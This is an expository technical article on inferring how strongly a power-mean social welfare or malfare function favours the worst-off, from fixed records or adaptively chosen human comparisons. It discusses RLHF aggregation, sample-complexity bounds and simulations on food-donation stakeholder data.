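# Learning from human comparisons how much a welfare function should favour the worst-off

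## The aggregation parameter and why it is usually set by hand

A social welfare function is a rule that combines a list of utilities into one score. Each utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person or group, or how well it meets one objective. Economists use these functions to compare policies that help some people and hurt others. AI developers need them too, because they train a single model on the judgements of people who disagree, or toward conflicting goals. The function's aggregation parameter is a number that sets how strongly the score favours the worst-off. Designers nearly always choose this number themselves, but a small body of research tries to infer it from the choices people make.

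### The power mean

Most of this research uses one family of welfare functions, the power means. For utilities u₁, …, uₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, the power mean is

M_p(u) = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

The exponent p is the aggregation parameter. At p = 1, the score is the weighted average of the utilities, which economists call utilitarian welfare. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the weighted geometric mean, or Nash welfare. As p falls toward minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest utility, which is called egalitarian welfare.

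Take two groups of equal weight and two options. One option gives them utilities of 4 and 1, the other gives them 2 each.

| p | Score of (4, 1) | Score of (2, 2) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 2.5 | 2 | (4, 1) |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2 | (4, 1) |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 2 | 2 | tie |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| −∞ (minimum) | 1 | 2 | (2, 2) |

As p falls, the score of an unequal list always falls while the score of (2, 2) stays at 2, so the two scores cross only once. If someone ranks options by a power mean, picking (4, 1) over (2, 2) means their p is above 0, and picking (2, 2) means it is below 0. Other pairs test other values of p. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) contrasts (3, 0) with (1, 1), where the preference switches at a p of about 0.63. A person who chose (4, 1) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second would have a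 p between 0 and 0.63, and learning the parameter from comparisons is based on narrowing its range in this way.

The weights set how much each group counts regardless of its utility, often in proportion to its share of the population, while the exponent p sets how much being badly off counts, whichever group that is. The weights still affect what a person's answer implies about p. If the group with utility 4 has three quarters of the weight, the value of p at which the preference switches between (4, 1) and (2, 2) moves from 0 to about −1.58. The weights stop mattering only in the limit as p goes to −∞, where welfare equals the lowest group's utility, however small that group is.

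Economists usually express the parameter as inequality aversion, epsilon, which equals 1 − p. In the option (4, 1), a tiny gain to the worse-off group adds 4^epsilon times as much to the score as the same gain to the better-off group. That ratio is 1 at epsilon 0, 4 at epsilon 1 and 16 at epsilon 2. The name goes back to the index of inequality that Anthony Atkinson published in 1970. Cousins (2021) shows in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* that the power mean is the average multiplied by one minus Atkinson's index. For (4, 1) the average is 2.5 and the geometric mean is 2, so at epsilon 1 the index is 0.2. A society with that aversion would give up a fifth of its average utility to have the rest spread evenly.

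### The axioms

The argument for choosing this family over other ways to combine numbers rests on the axioms listed below. Cousins traces the first four to work by Amartya Sen (1977) and Kevin Roberts (1980), and the fifth to Gérard Debreu and William Gorman.

1. Monotonicity: if somebody gains and nobody loses, the score goes up.
2. Symmetry: the score does not depend on people's names.
3. Continuity: tiny changes in utility cannot make the ranking jump.
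4. Independence of unconcerned agents: people who fare the same under both options have no influence on which one ranks higher.
5. Independence of common scale: multiplying everyone's utility by the same positive number leaves the ranking alone.
6. Multiplicative linearity: doubling every utility doubles the score.
7. Unit scale: if everyone has a utility of 1, the score is 1.

The first five axioms already force the score to rank options by a sum of powers (or logarithms) of the utilities. The last two, which are Cousins's own, fix the units, leaving the power mean. An eighth axiom, the Pigou-Dalton principle, limits p to 1 or less by requiring that welfare never fall when utilities move closer to an unchanged average. The minimum is a limiting case that violates monotonicity as stated, since it gives (1, 4) and (1, 2) the same score.

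Most of these conditions are mild, but the one about common scale makes a strong assumption. d'Aspremont (1985), in *Axioms for Social Welfare Orderings*, explains that this kind of ranking needs a non-arbitrary zero point common to everyone, such as a poverty line. If we add 2 to every utility in the example, the options become (6, 3) and (4, 4), and their geometric means, which were tied, become 4.24 and 4. If the zero is arbitrary, adding the same constant to everyone's utility must never change the ranking. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, report that the standard axioms with continuity then leave only the utilitarian sum. Replacing continuity with a weak equity condition allows one alternative to the sum, leximin, which compares the worst-off first and breaks ties by the next worst-off. Both cases rule out the rankings between the sum and leximin,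 so there is no p to learn.

Negative utilities also cause a problem. The corresponding theorem in Blackorby and Bossert, which covers both negative and positive utilities, yields only exponents above 0. The geometric mean and all more egalitarian rules except leximin require positive utilities.

### Welfare and malfare

Machine learning systems usually come with losses, such as error rates, rather than utilities. Cousins calls a power mean of losses a malfare function. A designer tries to minimise it, so the effect of p reverses. A p of 1 or more now favours the worst-off, and at p = infinity only the largest loss counts.

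Malfare is needed as a separate concept because, if utility is defined as a constant minus the loss, the ranking of models can depend on the constant. Suppose one model gives two equal groups losses of 1 and 4, and another gives both a loss of 3. With a constant of 5, the utilities are (4, 1) and (2, 2), and Nash welfare ties. With a constant of 6, they are (5, 2) and (3, 3), and the unequal model wins. With 4.5, the equal model wins. Malfare needs no such constant. At p = 2 the unequal model has the lower malfare (2.92 against 3), and at p = 3 it has the higher (3.19 against 3). For losses with no upper bound, such as squared error, no constant is large enough to keep every utility positive, and as the constant grows, every power mean approaches the plain average. Only the average and the two worst-case rules always rank models the same way after losses are converted to utilities.

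Welfare and malfare functions also differ in how much data they need. Suppose everyone in one group has utility 1, while each member of a second group has utility 1 with a probability of 1 percent and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the true Nash welfare is 0.1. A sample of 50 people from the second group will include nobody with utility 1 about 60 percent of the time. The estimated Nash welfare is then 0, although the estimated average utility across the two groups is off by only 0.005. If the second group's weight is a tenth, the true Nash welfare is 0.63 and the estimate is still 0. Cousins uses this construction to prove that Nash welfare with unequal weights can require arbitrarily large samples, whereas estimating any fair malfare function is about as easy as estimating the groups' losses. So a finding about p for benefits does not carry over to harms, which need separate study.

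### A rival family: the ordered weighted average

The ordered weighted average is another way, besides power means, to favour the worst-off by degrees. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and assigns a weight to each rank. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest rank gives the minimum. With two groups, a weight of v on the worse-off and 1 − v on the other gives (4, 1) a score of 4 − 3v. Since (2, 2) always scores 2, it ranks higher than (4, 1) once v exceeds 2/3.

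The ordered weighted average does not need a meaningful zero, because adding a constant to everyone's utility never changes its ranking of the options. But it breaks the axiom about unconcerned agents. Give three people rank weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, starting with the worst-off, and let the third person's utility be 0 under both options. Then (4, 1, 0) scores 0.8 and (2, 2, 0) scores 1. If the third person has 10 under both options, the scores are 3.1 and 2.8, so the order flips even though that person has no stake in the choice. Whether people's judgements work this way is an empirical question. If someone's choices do follow the ordered weighted average, fitting a power mean to them would still produce an estimate of p, but the estimate could be misleading. Pardeshi and colleagues mention earlier work by Melnikov and Hüllermeier on learning with the ordered weighted average, but their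 guarantees are for power means.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a language model on people's judgements, starts with annotators who read two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model to score responses so that the scores predict the annotators' choices. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response y to response z with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, this probability is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if y scores 1 point higher than z, and to 88 percent if y scores 2 points higher. Developers choose the reward model that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. They then adjust the policy, which for a language model is its distribution over responses, to raise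 the expected reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

When annotators disagree, this procedure aggregates their preferences even if the designer has not chosen an aggregation rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. This ranking has no parameter p, so a designer who wants to control p has to estimate a separate utility for each group or objective and then combine them explicitly.

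The Bradley-Terry model makes that step awkward. It depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves its predictions unchanged, but the power mean needs a fixed zero. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) fixes the zero by assuming that each objective's average reward under some baseline policy equals a known constant. This makes the formula usable, but the constant is a convention, and a different one would change what a given p means in practice.

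An annotator who picks the better of two answers reveals something about utilities. To learn p, a researcher needs a different kind of comparison, in which someone judges between whole distributions of known utilities, such as (4, 1) and (2, 2).

### Groups of people and lists of objectives

The power mean has two uses in alignment. It can combine utilities across groups of people, such as younger and older users, in which case p expresses a view about fairness. It can also combine utilities across objectives, such as a response's helpfulness and harmlessness, in which case p describes how far a high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. An answer that is helpful but not funny treats nobody unjustly, so a low p across objectives is closer to a quality standard requiring that a response have no serious weakness.

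The same mathematics can combine objectives or combine groups of people, and a system may need to do both. In Xiong and Singh's set-up, each group has its own weights and its own p for combining the objectives, and another exponent combines the groups' dissatisfaction as malfare. These exponents describe different trade-offs, so the p that people reveal when they divide benefits between strangers is poor evidence of how they would trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

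### How designers choose p

The usual choice is p = 1, a weighted sum. When Xiong and Singh reviewed methods for training on several objectives in February 2025, they found that nearly all of them used a weighted sum and only one allowed other exponents. Much of the reason is convenience. Developers who have trained one policy per objective can get the best combined policy without further training by multiplying the policies together, each raised to the power of its weight, but this works only when p = 1.

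There is also a principled argument for adding up users' utilities in RLHF, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases on a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society both obey the axioms of expected utility, society treats individuals symmetrically, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be the sum of utilities. Consider a coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Each group's expected utility is 2.5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain 2.5. Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean, is 2 however the coin lands but 2.5 for the certain outcome, so a planner who maximises its expected value will refuse a toss that everyone concerned regards as no worse. The theorem does not settle the choice of p, but defenders of a p below 1 must either say that this refusal is right, because the toss is sure to leave somebody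 badly off, or give up expected utility for society as a whole.

Other designers optimise only for the worst case. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, maximises the lowest group's utility. Group Robust Preference Optimization, from the same year, minimises the largest training loss of any group, which is malfare at p = infinity. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the latter can still leave a group far from the best result it could have had, even when that group's loss is below the maximum.

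Choices between these extremes are rarer. *GTAlign* (2025) scores a conversation by the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the language model's. It justifies this choice by symmetry and monotonicity, but every power mean with equal weights and a finite p has those properties, at least while utilities are positive. Its principle that total welfare cannot rise while either side stays at zero narrows the choice more, but still allows every p of 0 or less. The designers therefore chose one value from the wide range compatible with their reasons.

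Pardeshi and colleagues argue that competent decision makers often have a welfare function in mind without ever stating it. Their example is the thousands of decisions that American health officials made during the Covid-19 pandemic about schools, restaurants and masks, each of which helped some people at the expense of others. Recovering the function would let outsiders see the officials' priorities and perhaps apply them to new cases. Learning the function is also more practical than asking officials to state it because, as Halpern and colleagues note about alignment in general, people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it formally. Most officials could choose between (4, 1) and (2, 2), even though few could name their exponent.

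Learning p from people's choices bases a very important parameter on evidence instead of the designer's assertion, but the designer must still decide whose choices count, how to measure the utilities and which family of functions to fit. A value that describes what people chose may also be a bad guide to what they should have chosen, particularly if they chose in haste or under political pressure.

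Xiong and Singh's method estimates the weights from how often each group names an objective as the one on which two responses differ most, but it takes p as given. They list learning p from preference feedback as future work. In *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) have since used comparison questions to search for an unknown malfare exponent of 1 or more, though the respondents in their experiments were language models rather than people.

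## Learning the parameter from a fixed set of comparisons

Suppose a researcher has a record of past decisions, knows how each option would have affected everyone concerned, and cannot ask the decision maker any more questions. The researcher wants to find the power mean that best explains the decisions. Pardeshi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) calculated how many decisions this requires. They also built a method for finding the power mean's parameter, p, and tested it in simulations.

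### Two kinds of record

Each option gives each of d people or groups a positive utility, which the researcher knows exactly. The data consist of either lists of utilities, each with a welfare score, or pairs of lists, with a label showing which one the decision maker preferred.

The power mean of (c, c) is c for every p, so scoring (4, 1) means naming the utility that would be just as good overall if both groups had it. Officials rarely produce such numbers, so Pardeshi and colleagues regard choices as more natural data than scores.

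With either record, the learner picks the p that fits best, and also the weights if those are unknown. The theorems show that, with high probability, the fitted function's error on new cases exceeds that of the best available power mean by at most an amount that shrinks toward zero as the record grows. This requires the entries in the record and the new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution.

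The basic theorems hold even if the decision maker follows another rule, such as the ordered weighted average, but the best power mean may then predict the choices poorly.

### Scores: one crossing per list

Scores are the easier case because a power mean never falls as p rises. If the weights are known and the scores contain no errors, the score of a single unequal list is enough to determine p. For example, if the weights are equal, an official who gives (4, 1) a score of 2.25 must have a p of 0.5.

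Real scores contain errors, so the learner needs many scores. It needs more when the family of functions is more flexible, because a very flexible family can fit the errors as well as the pattern. The pseudo-dimension measures this flexibility. If each list of utilities has a threshold, a given p puts each list's score above or below its threshold. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of lists for which, with suitable thresholds, varying p produces every combination of above and below.

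For power means with known weights, this number is 1. Take (4, 1) with a threshold of 2 and (9, 1) with a threshold of 4. The first score passes its threshold at p = 0 and the second at p = 0.5. As p rises, both scores are below their thresholds at first, then only the score of (4, 1) is above, then both are. No value of p puts (9, 1) above and (4, 1) below. Any two lists can produce at most three of the four combinations, because each score can cross its threshold only once and always upward. This holds for any number of people, so the number of scores needed does not grow with d.

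### Choices: several crossings per pair

A choice depends on the difference between two power means. Both means rise with p, but their difference can go up and down. In the examples with two equally weighted groups, the difference changed sign only once. With three equally weighted people it can change sign twice, as it does when (2, 2, 20) is compared with (1, 10, 10).

| p | Score of (2, 2, 20) | Score of (1, 10, 10) | Better option |
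|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | (2, 2, 20) |
| 0 | 4.31 | 4.64 | (1, 10, 10) |
| −1 | 2.86 | 2.5 | (2, 2, 20) |
| −∞ | 2 | 1 | (2, 2, 20) |

The preference between (2, 2, 20) and (1, 10, 10) switches at p of about −0.53 and again at about 0.53. Utilitarians prefer (2, 2, 20) because its total is larger, and egalitarians prefer it because its lowest utility is larger. Only people whose p is between those two values prefer (1, 10, 10). So someone who chooses (2, 2, 20) could have a p above the higher value or below the lower one.

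Pardeshi and colleagues limit how often such switches can happen by writing each power u^p as an exponential, e^(p log u). Comparing two options then means comparing two weighted sums of exponentials. A theorem related to Descartes' rule of signs limits how many values of p can make two such sums equal. The preference therefore switches at most d − 1 times if everyone has equal weight, and at most 2d − 1 times otherwise.

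The rest of the proof counts the sets of answers that m comparisons can produce. As p rises from minus infinity to infinity, the answer to each comparison switches at most 2d − 1 times, so there are at most (2d − 1)m + 1 different sets of answers. The family can produce every possible set only if this bound is at least 2^m. With 18 people, the bound for eight comparisons is 281, which doesn't rule out producing all 256 possible sets. For nine comparisons the bound is 316, but there are 512 possible sets, so the family can't produce them all.

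The VC dimension of a family of functions is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which those functions can produce every possible combination of answers. It is the counterpart of the pseudo-dimension for yes-or-no answers. When the weights are known, the VC dimension is below 2(log₂ d + 1), so doubling the number of people, d, raises this bound by only 2. The egalitarian minimum does not prevent learning, because it is the limit of the family. Pardeshi and colleagues contrast this with choice under uncertainty, where Basu and Echenique had found that the worst-case rule has an infinite VC dimension and cannot be learned in this sense.

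### Unknown weights

If the weights are also unknown, the learner must find d numbers, which are p and d − 1 of the weights, since the weights sum to 1. The proof starts by holding p fixed. Each person then contributes their weight times u^p − v^p, and the sign of the total determines the answer (reversed when p is negative). This is a linear classifier, which can give at most (n + 1)^d different sets of answers to n comparisons.

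When p varies, the collection of available answer sets can change only at values of p where d of the comparisons become linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted combination of the others. The theorem about exponentials limits how many such values exist. Multiplying the two limits gives a VC dimension below 8(d log₂ d + 1). For 18 people, this bound is about 608, compared with about 10 from the general formula for known weights.

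These are upper limits, and the true dimensions could be much smaller. The published paper therefore adds lower limits, but its main text swaps them, giving d − 1 for known weights and log₂ d + 1 for unknown weights. This cannot be right, because with 18 people the known-weights dimension would have to be both at least 17 and below 10.4.

The proofs in the appendix fit the opposite assignment. For known weights, Pardeshi and colleagues arrange all possible answer sets in a sequence where neighbours differ in one answer. They then construct pairs of options whose order switches at the values of p needed to produce that sequence, which gives a bound of log₂ d + 1. For unknown weights, they set p to 1, which leaves a linear classifier with a dimension of at least d − 1.

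With the labels corrected, the upper and lower limits for known weights are within a factor of two of each other. For unknown weights, the lower limit grows like d and the upper limit like d log d. In a February 2024 draft, Pardeshi and colleagues could prove only the logarithmic lower limit for unknown weights and called a lower limit of order d an open problem, which the published argument about p = 1 resolves.

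They describe it as surprising that, even when the weights are known and p is the only unknown, the amount of data needed grows with the number of people. The construction shows why this happens. With more people, the answer to a comparison can switch more often as p varies, so varying this one number can produce more patterns of answers.

### How much data the learner needs

The table shows how the required number of observations grows, omitting constants and the dependence on the target accuracy. For a given setting, halving the permitted excess error takes roughly four times as much data.

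| Record | Known weights | Unknown weights | Error the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare scores | ξ² | ξ² d log d | Squared error of the predicted score |
| Choices without noise | log d | d log d | Share of choices predicted wrongly |
| Choices with random flips | log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | d log d / (1 − 2ρ)² | Share predicted wrongly, judged against the unflipped choices |
| Choices with logistic noise | τ² κ² | τ² κ² d log d | Logistic loss on the noisy choices |

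The term ξ is the highest possible utility multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest possible utilities. It appears because squared errors are larger when scores cover a wider range. It is absent when choices have no noise. In that case the learner predicts each choice either correctly or incorrectly, so the units of utility do not matter.

In the third row, ρ is the probability that an entry records the opposite of what the decision maker preferred. If a quarter of the entries are wrong, the learner needs 4 times as much data, and if 40 percent are wrong, 25 times as much. At 50 percent, the record contains no information. The method corrects for wrong entries by adjusting the loss, which requires knowing ρ or estimating it by testing candidate values on held-out data.

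Random flips are a crude model, because they make an obvious choice as error-prone as a close call. The logistic model in the last row ties mistakes to difficulty. The probability of choosing option u over option v is

M_p(u)^τ / (M_p(u)^τ + M_p(v)^τ)

where τ measures how consistent the decision maker is. At τ = 1, a utilitarian would choose (4, 1) over (2, 2) only 56 percent of the time, at τ = 10 about 90 percent, and at τ = 40 almost always. This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to the logarithm of welfare, so multiplying everyone's utility by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged.

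The learner now has to estimate τ as well. In the table, τ stands for the largest value the learner considers, and κ is the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest possible utilities. Large values of either allow very confident predictions, and logistic loss is high when a confident prediction is wrong. The rows limit different kinds of error, so their entries are not directly comparable, and the absence of d from the known-weights entry in the last row does not mean that noise makes learning easier in large groups. The proof for logistic noise also treats the two options' scores separately, and each score rises steadily with p.

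The constants in the published formula are large. For 18 people with no noise, guaranteeing an excess error below 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence takes about 4.2 million comparisons if the weights are known and about 300 million if they are unknown. This guarantee holds even for the worst possible distribution of cases, and the simulations needed far fewer comparisons. The theorems are useful for showing that the number of comparisons required grows slowly enough with group size to be practical for moderately sized groups.

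Learning a separate weight for each citizen of a large country would still be infeasible. Pardeshi and colleagues suggested in their draft that each "individual" could stand for a subpopulation, such as an income or ethnic group, weighted by its size. The researcher would then have a small d and known weights, which is the case in the table that needs the fewest comparisons.

### Finding the best fit

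The theorems assume that the learner has found the p and weights that best fit the record. Finding them can be difficult because the loss is not convex. A learner can minimise a convex loss from any starting point by repeatedly making small changes that reduce it, but here it can get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest.

The three-person example already has this problem. Suppose the record contains one choice, (2, 2, 20) over (1, 10, 10). Both p = 1 and p = −1 predict it correctly, but p = 0, halfway between them, does not. The loss is therefore higher at p = 0 than at either of the other two values, and a learner that starts on one side of this peak will never reach the other.

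Pardeshi and colleagues plot a more extreme case with six equally weighted people. One pair of options has five crossings, most of them between p = 1 and p = 6. Changing one option slightly reduces the number of crossings to three. If the decision maker preferred the same option in both comparisons, p must be above 6, but a downhill search can stop between 3 and 4, where its estimate still predicts an answer incorrectly. The two options' log scores differ by only about a millionth in the range shown. At realistic noise levels, choices between such options would be close to random, so comparisons with many crossings matter more for the proofs than for real data.

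The weights are easier to fit once p is fixed. As the weights move in a straight line from one set to another, the ratio of the two options' power means either never falls or never rises. The loss from a single comparison therefore has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. The summed loss from several comparisons still can, so there is no proof that a downhill search will find the best weights.

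The algorithm takes advantage of this difference by trying every p from −3.5 to 3.5 in steps of 0.1 (71 values) and adjusting the weights by gradient descent at each one. For choices, it also adjusts τ. The search for weights starts from d + 1 points, one with equal weights and one for each person where that person has nearly all the weight. The algorithm then keeps the p with the lowest loss. One graphics processor took about 30 minutes to check all 71 values.

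### Simulations with a food-donation service

To test the algorithm, the researchers needed utilities for a real group of people. They knew of no dataset that contained any when they wrote the February 2024 draft, but for the published version they used data from *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019). Lee, Kusbit and colleagues worked with an American nonprofit whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that distribute it. According to the abstract, stakeholders built computational models of their own views, and those models voted on their behalf about where donations should go.

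The dataset covers 18 stakeholders: donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the nonprofit's staff. Each stakeholder has a utility function, fitted to their pairwise comparisons, that rates the hundreds of organisations that could receive a donation. The ratings use eight features, including travel time, the local poverty rate, the organisation's size and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. Each possible recipient therefore has a list of 18 utilities, one from each stakeholder's function.

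Those utilities measure how well a decision fits each stakeholder's view of where food should go. A volunteer who cares about poverty rates a poor neighbourhood highly, even if the drive is long. A low p here would protect the stakeholder whose view the decision fits least, who may not be the person with the least food.

Only the utilities came from people. Pardeshi and colleagues chose a p and a random set of weights, used them to calculate the welfare of each option, added noise, and checked whether the algorithm could recover those values. No one at the nonprofit judged the options for this study. The simulations test the algorithm on a decision maker who follows a power mean exactly, apart from noise of the assumed kind. They provide no evidence about whether the judgments of the nonprofit's staff follow a power mean or, if they do, what its p is.

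For scores, the true p was 2.72, an odd value for a welfare function because any p above 1 favours the better-off. It gives (4, 1) a score of 3.13, well above the average of 2.5. The samples contained 50 to 800 scores, and the added noise had a standard deviation between zero and a sixth of the gap between the highest and lowest utility in the list. The learned functions predicted new scores about as accurately as the true one. Average learned values of p stayed between roughly 2.65 and 2.85, and moved closer to 2.72 with more data and less noise. The algorithm could hardly have done better, because the grid's nearest value was 2.7.

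For choices, the true p was −1.62. The researchers took samples of 500 to 8,000 options, compared each with ten others chosen at random, and set τ at values from 0.1, where choices are close to random, to 100, where mistakes are rare. When tested on choices without noise, the fitted function predicted between roughly 60 percent and nearly all of them correctly, and it did better with more data and a higher τ. At the two noisiest settings, it predicted the noiseless choices much better than the noisy ones, so it was learning the underlying preferences despite the errors.

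The learned p was much less precise, varying from about −2.5 to about −0.5 across noise levels and sample sizes. These values represent very different attitudes to inequality. For the option (4, 1), a tiny gain to the worse-off group counts 8 times as much as the same gain to the better-off group when p is −0.5, 38 times as much at the true p, and 128 times as much when p is −2.5.

Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that the loss changes less with p when p is negative. To check, they repeated the simulation with a true p of 1.62 and report a more consistent estimate, though the plotted values still run from about 1.5 to 3. The formula is symmetric between positive and negative p, because replacing every utility with its reciprocal has the same effect as replacing p with −p. If negative values are harder to learn here, it must be because of how these 18 people's utilities are spread, and positive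 values could be harder to learn for another group.

The effect of noise is less clear for the learned parameters than for the predictions. The paper reports that the learned weights, and the learned p in the second simulation, get closer to their true values as τ decreases. But the paper defines τ so that lower values mean noisier choices, and the predictions became less accurate as τ decreased. The paper may have misstated the direction of the effect on the parameters.

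A separate set of simulations used artificial utilities between 1 and 1,000 for groups of 5, 10, 25 and 50 people. The true p was 0.9 and τ was 10, so on average only 71 percent of the training choices matched the decision maker's real preference. With known weights, average accuracy on noiseless choices was above 93 percent for every group size. With unknown weights, accuracy fell as groups grew, but it became very high for every group size with enough data. The curves for the four group sizes lined up when the researchers rescaled the sample sizes using d log d, as the theorem predicts.

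### Predicting choices and recovering p

High accuracy does not show that the algorithm has found p. In the artificial simulations, a true p of 0.9 is so close to 1 that someone who knew the weights and assumed a weighted average (p = 1) would probably also predict nearly every choice.

The theorems for choices likewise limit the error in predicting new choices drawn from the same distribution, but not the distance between the learned p and the true one. Suppose every comparison in the record is between (4, 1) and (2, 2), up to a common scale, and the decision maker always picks the unequal option. Any p above 0 predicts this perfectly, so a learner can settle on 0.9 when the truth is 0.1 and still satisfy the guarantee. In a new kind of comparison, (9, 1) against (4, 4), the preference switches at p = 0.5, so the learner predicts (9, 1) but the decision maker chooses (4, 4).

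More data of the same kind would not help, because none of the recorded comparisons test values of p between 0 and 1. Even with varied comparisons, several values of p may fit, especially when the weights are also unknown.

The guarantee is enough for imitating a decision maker in cases similar to those in the data. Understanding the decision maker's priorities requires a roughly correct estimate of p. So does imitation in a new domain, where values of p that predicted the same choices in the old cases may predict different ones. Pardeshi and colleagues mention other domains as an application, but their theorems for comparisons support only predictions about cases similar to those in the data.

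### Where the utilities come from

The theorems also take the utilities as given. In the food-donation data, the utilities are estimates from fitted models. Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are imperfect and leave the effect of errors to future work. An error in the utilities could easily be mistaken for an attitude to inequality. Suppose an option's estimated utilities are (4, 1) but its true utilities are (4, 2). A utilitarian and a Nash decision maker would both choose it over (2, 2), but a researcher using the estimates would conclude that p must be above 0.

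Treating utilities as known is a strong assumption when the only evidence about them is a set of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that two populations can produce identical comparison data even though the same response gives them different total welfare. Win rates measure how many people prefer a response, but they indicate only imperfectly how much people gain from it. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) addresses the earlier step of estimating utilities. It assumes that each person's utility is a linear function of an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text or image, and studies what a few comparisons per person can reveal about a large population. Such results could eventually supply the utilities, but their errors would carry over into the estimate of p.

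Some of the same researchers have since worked on related problems. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe the work on learning welfare functions alongside methods for training with a chosen p and for preparing several policies when p is uncertain. Another of their projects learns a collection of reward functions instead of a single aggregate, so that for any two responses, the share of functions that score one higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. None of these methods narrows the range of p consistent with a given record of comparisons. Becquey and colleagues address this problem by letting the researcher choose each new comparison based on the previous answers.

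## Choosing which comparisons to ask

A researcher who can question the decision maker does not need a large record of past choices. If the researcher chooses each comparison based on the answers so far, a handful of comparisons can confine p to a narrow range.

### Halving the range

With two equally weighted groups, these three comparisons test three values of p.

| Comparison | Tie at | Choosing the unequal option means |
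|---|---|---|
| (9, 1) or (4, 4) | p = 0.5 | p is above 0.5 |
| (4, 1) or (2, 2) | p = 0 | p is above 0 |
| (6, 3) or (4, 4) | p = −1 | p is above −1 |

Suppose a respondent starts with the middle row and picks (2, 2), so p is below 0. Asking about (9, 1) and (4, 4) would then add nothing, because anyone with a p below 0 picks (4, 4). The researcher asks about (6, 3) and (4, 4) instead, and the respondent picks (6, 3). That places p between −1 and 0, or inequality aversion between 1 and 2. A good next question is (9, 2.25) against (4, 4), which ties at p = −0.5, so either answer halves the range. Ten such questions would leave a range about 0.001 wide. Many comparisons in a fixed record are as redundant as (9, 1) against (4, 4) is for this respondent.

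The researcher can construct a suitable question for any value of p by taking an unequal list, calculating its power mean at that p, and comparing the list with an alternative in which everyone gets that mean. Because one option is equal, the preference switches only once as p increases. This avoids the problem with pairs such as (2, 2, 20) and (1, 10, 10), where the same answer fits both high and low values of p.

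The range of p extends to infinity, so it can't be halved, and changing p by 1 can have a large effect or almost none, depending on the starting value.

### Measuring distance in malfare

Becquey and colleagues deal with both problems by changing the measure of distance. They assume that the decision maker ranks outcomes by malfare, with known weights and an unknown exponent p of 1 or more. They define the distance between two exponents as the largest difference that switching from one to the other can make to an outcome's malfare score.

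Take an outcome in which half the population suffers a harm of 1 and the other half suffers none.

| p | Malfare |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.99 |
| ∞ | 1 |

Going from p = 1 to p = 2 changes the malfare by 0.21, while going from p = 10 to infinity changes it by only 0.07. On the malfare scale, p = infinity is just the upper end of the range, and the midpoint is 0.75, which corresponds to a p of about 2.4. The question that tests this value is whether it would be worse for half the population to suffer a harm of 1 or for everyone to suffer 0.75. Someone who would rather everyone suffer 0.75 has a p above 2.4, and the next question can raise the shared harm to 0.875, which tests a p of about 5.2.

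If groups with a total weight of w suffer a harm of 1 and the rest suffer none, the malfare is w^(1/p). The distance between exponents p and q is the largest gap between w^(1/p) and w^(1/q), where w can be the total weight of any set of groups. Harms need an upper limit, here 1, because doubling every harm doubles the gap.

A small distance, unlike a small error in p, directly limits how bad a choice based on the estimate can be. If the estimated malfare of every outcome is within ε of its true malfare, the outcome with the lowest estimate has a true malfare at most 2ε above the lowest available. (Here ε is the permitted error, not inequality aversion.) With two equal groups and ε = 0.01, an estimate of p = 1 allows a true p of up to 1.03. An estimate of 20 allows a true p from about 15 to 28, but malfare changes little within that range.

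### How many questions the search needs

A question with two possible answers can at best halve the range. The search can stop when the range is 2ε wide, since its midpoint is then within ε of every remaining value. This suggests that the search should take about log₂(R/2ε) questions, where R is the width of the initial range.

The complication is that these distances do not add up like lengths on a ruler. With 16 equal groups, the distance from p = 1 to p = 2 is 0.25, and the largest gap arises when four groups suffer. The distance from 2 to 4 is also 0.25, but now the largest gap arises when one group suffers. From 1 to 4 the distance is only 0.47, because no single outcome produces both gaps in full. Becquey and colleagues therefore define a second measure, the smallest one that does add up and never falls below the true distance. They prove that the number of questions N needed in the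 worst case satisfies

⌈log₂⌈Δ/(2ε) − 1⌉⌉ ≤ N ≤ ⌈log₂⌈Δ*/(2ε)⌉⌉

where Δ is the true distance between the ends of the range, Δ* is the additive one, and the brackets mean rounding up.

With two equal groups, both distances from p = 1 to infinity are 0.5 and the two bounds agree. Five questions are enough for ε = 0.01 and 12 for ε = 0.0001, so a hundredfold gain in precision takes seven more questions. With very many equal groups, the number of questions grows like the logarithm of log(p/q)/ε, where the range now runs from q to p. Extending the range from 1–10 to 1–100 doubles log(p/q), which adds about one question.

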